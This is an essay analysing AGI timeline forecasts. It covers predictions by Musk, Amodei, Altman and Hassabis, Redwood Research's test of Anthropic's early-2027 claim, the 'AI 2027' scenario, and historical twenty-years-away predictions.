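In April 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Sceptics suspect that heads of AI companies will always say AGI is two to five years away, because that is soon enough to attract investors and far enough off to leave time to spend their money. If so, each leader's predicted year should move later by about one year per year. The table lists public statements by Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

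| Speaker | Date | Prediction | Years named or implied | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk | July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than people in under five years | by 2025 | |
| | April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest person within two years | by 2026 | |
| | January 2026 | AI smarter than any person by the end of the next year | by 2027 | 0.4 |
| Amodei | August 2023 | AI that converses like an educated person in two or three years | 2025–2026 | |
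| | March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | late 2026 or early 2027 | |
| | January 2026 | "Powerful AI", perhaps in one to two years | 2027–2028 | 0.6 |
| Altman | January 2025 | AGI during the current US presidential term | by January 2029 | |
| | February 2026 | Early superintelligence in a couple of years | by the end of 2028 | 0 |
| Hassabis | 2010 | AGI as a twenty-year project | 2030 | |
| | January 2025 | AGI in three to five years | 2028–2030 | |
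| | January 2026 | 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade | 2030 | 0 |

These slopes use the latest year for Musk and the midpoint of each range for Amodei. They are rough because each rests on only two or three statements, and Hassabis's entry for 2010 relies on his own later description of DeepMind's plan. Still, none is close to 1. Musk has postponed his deadline twice, but it was five years away in 2020 and about two years away in 2026. Altman and Hassabis have kept roughly the same dates as time has passed.

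The predicted events also became harder. Amodei's 2023 prediction was about holding a conversation, and by 2025 he was predicting AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners. His date for the same achievement may not have slipped at all. But a changing target can hide a failure as easily as exaggerate one, because a leader who redefines the goal each time never has to admit missing a date.

Two scorers came to opposite conclusions about company leaders' near-term predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed. Three of the four were about 2025: Musk's that AI would be smarter than any person, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce. Todd thought that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic,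 and closer to the truth than most forecasters. The ledger grades the most prominent predictions on whether they came true on time, whereas Todd looked at how far off leaders were and found that what they expected in six months usually took between six and eighteen.

So the wait that a leader forecasts should be multiplied by between one and three. Anthropic's forecast of March 2025 implied a wait of about two years, which gives a date between early 2027 and early 2031. The rule is based on eighteen months of short forecasts, and nobody knows whether it works for longer ones.

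### Anthropic's early 2027

Anthropic's prediction is the easiest of these to test, because the company put it in a written submission to the US government. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a way to check it. It took "powerful AI" to mean systems that could do three things almost without human help: AI research and development, the remote scientific work of most companies in most fields, and the great majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed.

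Redwood's analyst gave it a 6% chance, although he thought AI this powerful was more likely than not within ten years. He assumed Anthropic meant about 50%, and pointed out that one miss should not count too heavily against such a forecast. He is right, because if powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, the result favours Redwood's forecast by less than two to one (94% to 50%), whereas if it does arrive, the result favours Anthropic's by more than eight to one (50% to 6%).

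To check Anthropic's prediction without waiting until 2027, he worked out what should happen earlier if it were right. He compressed the sequence of events in *AI 2027* to 60% of its length and placed powerful AI in March 2027. On that schedule, AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast in March 2026, almost 3 times in June and about 5 times in September, and takes over research engineering entirely by December. He himself expected AI to make them about twice as fast by early 2027.

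People disagree about the results so far. Anthropic's employees reported an average factor of 4 in April 2026, which was ahead of even the aggressive schedule. Kokotajlo thought they were probably overestimating and put the factor at 2 in August, which was well behind that schedule but ahead of Redwood's expectation. Redwood had also relied on METR's trend, which implied that AI would manage three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026. AI reached that level in April.

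Redwood's analyst has since come to expect faster progress, and he explained why in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He had expected AI to handle software tasks about four times as long as METR's when the results were easy and cheap to check, but the real factor was around twenty. Early 2027 still looks soon for powerful AI, because most of the methods in Lifland and Halstead's November update put a superhuman AI researcher between the middle of 2027 and the middle of 2028, and Redwood's version of powerful AI has to do much more than research AI.

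### Are 2027 and 2030 the new habitual years?

The title of *AI 2027* has needed repeated explanation. A note added in November 2025 says that 2027 was its authors' most likely single year at publication, and that their medians were later. The most likely year can be years before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 45% to everything afterwards. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, when the running total passes 50%.

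The date also partly reflects when the group began drafting. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 then, and it had moved to 2028 by the time they published. Their way of writing may also have favoured an early date. They wrote one period at a time, asking what would probably happen next, and a story built from likely steps tends to leave out delays. If each of ten independent steps has an 80% chance of being on time, the chance that all ten are is only about 11%.

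People repeat a forecast's title more than a footnote about its medians. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* listed nine predictions for the coming year, and the last was simply "AGI 2027". Lee complained that nobody could grade it because it was the only one of the nine without a definition. The report grades its predictions every year, and it rated two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

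Forecasts of 2027 are hard to explain by a preference for round numbers, and the people who name the year have different reasons. Kokotajlo had been naming it since 2022 and Anthropic since 2025, while Lifland adopted it in November 2026 after his median had been later. The *AI 2027* team dropped the year for most of 2025 and 2026, even though keeping it would have suited their title, so they were not repeating it out of habit. Benaich gives no definition or argument for the year and seems to have borrowed it.

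The evidence that forecasters choose 2030 out of habit is stronger. Half of the forecasters in a 2025 survey by AI Digest, a group that explains AI trends, expected human-level AI by 2030, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Hassabis has named the same year, and it was also the LEAP experts' median forecast for AI that reliably does eight-hour software tasks. But for a forecast made in 2025, "2030" and "five years" are the same answer, so only later forecasts can show whether people keep predicting 2030 or keep predicting five years ahead.

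### Stopped clocks

If everyone always says that human-level AI is twenty years away, the people who said so about twenty years before it arrives will seem to have foreseen it, but only because of when they were asked. If a forecast counts as right when it is within five years of the actual date, an arrival in 2028 would make everyone who spoke between 2003 and 2013 right, while an arrival in 2050 would make everyone who spoke between 2025 and 2035 right.

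Forecasts from 2005 to 2012 that put human-level AI twenty years away pointed to dates between 2025 and 2032, a period that has now begun. By the stricter definitions, human-level AI has not arrived as of December 2026. Lifland and his colleagues still place AI that matches top experts in all areas in the future, and Todd finds that most of the economy is carrying on as normal. But AI has solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, and nobody can now dismiss a date around 2030 as another prediction bound to fail.

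The table shows how many years too late (+) or too early (−) median dates from roughly that period would be for three possible arrival years.

| Forecasters | Median date | Arrival in 2028 | Arrival in 2035 | Arrival in 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Futurists since 2000 | 2030 | +2 | −5 | −20 |
| AGI researchers since 2000 | 2033 | +5 | −2 | −17 |
| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | 2040 | +12 | +5 | −10 |
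| Other AI researchers since 2000 | 2051 | +23 | +16 | +1 |
| Technology specialists, 2005 | 2085 | +57 | +50 | +35 |

If human-level AI arrives in 2028, the futurists' forecasts will have been two decades closer than those of mainstream AI researchers, but that alone won't show that the futurists understood AI better. Someone who says "twenty years" out of habit, regardless of progress in AI, would also have been right in 2008. Evidence of skill would be a forecaster having said "forty years" in 1988 and "twenty" in 2008, or having given reasons that turned out to be right.

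Kurzweil does better than most on this test. He has predicted 2029 since 1999, so his date has not stayed twenty years ahead. He also gave a reason, the growth of computing power, which has driven much of the progress. But repeating the date does not make it more than one forecast, and so many people have named different years that one of them was bound to be right.

The early arrival of human-level AI would also not refute everyone whose median date was later. Müller and Bostrom's respondents, taken together, gave it a 10% chance by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. A straight line between those points gives 28% by 2030. Arrival by then would not be a big surprise at those odds, so their forecast should lose only a little credibility relative to one that gave a 50% chance by 2030.

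Company leaders predict shorter timelines, which makes their forecasts easier to check. Someone who says "two years" every year will eventually be right, but only after a series of misses that are on record. If AI passes the smartest people in 2027, Musk's latest deadline will have held, but anyone scoring his forecasts will also have to count the deadlines he set for 2025 and 2026.
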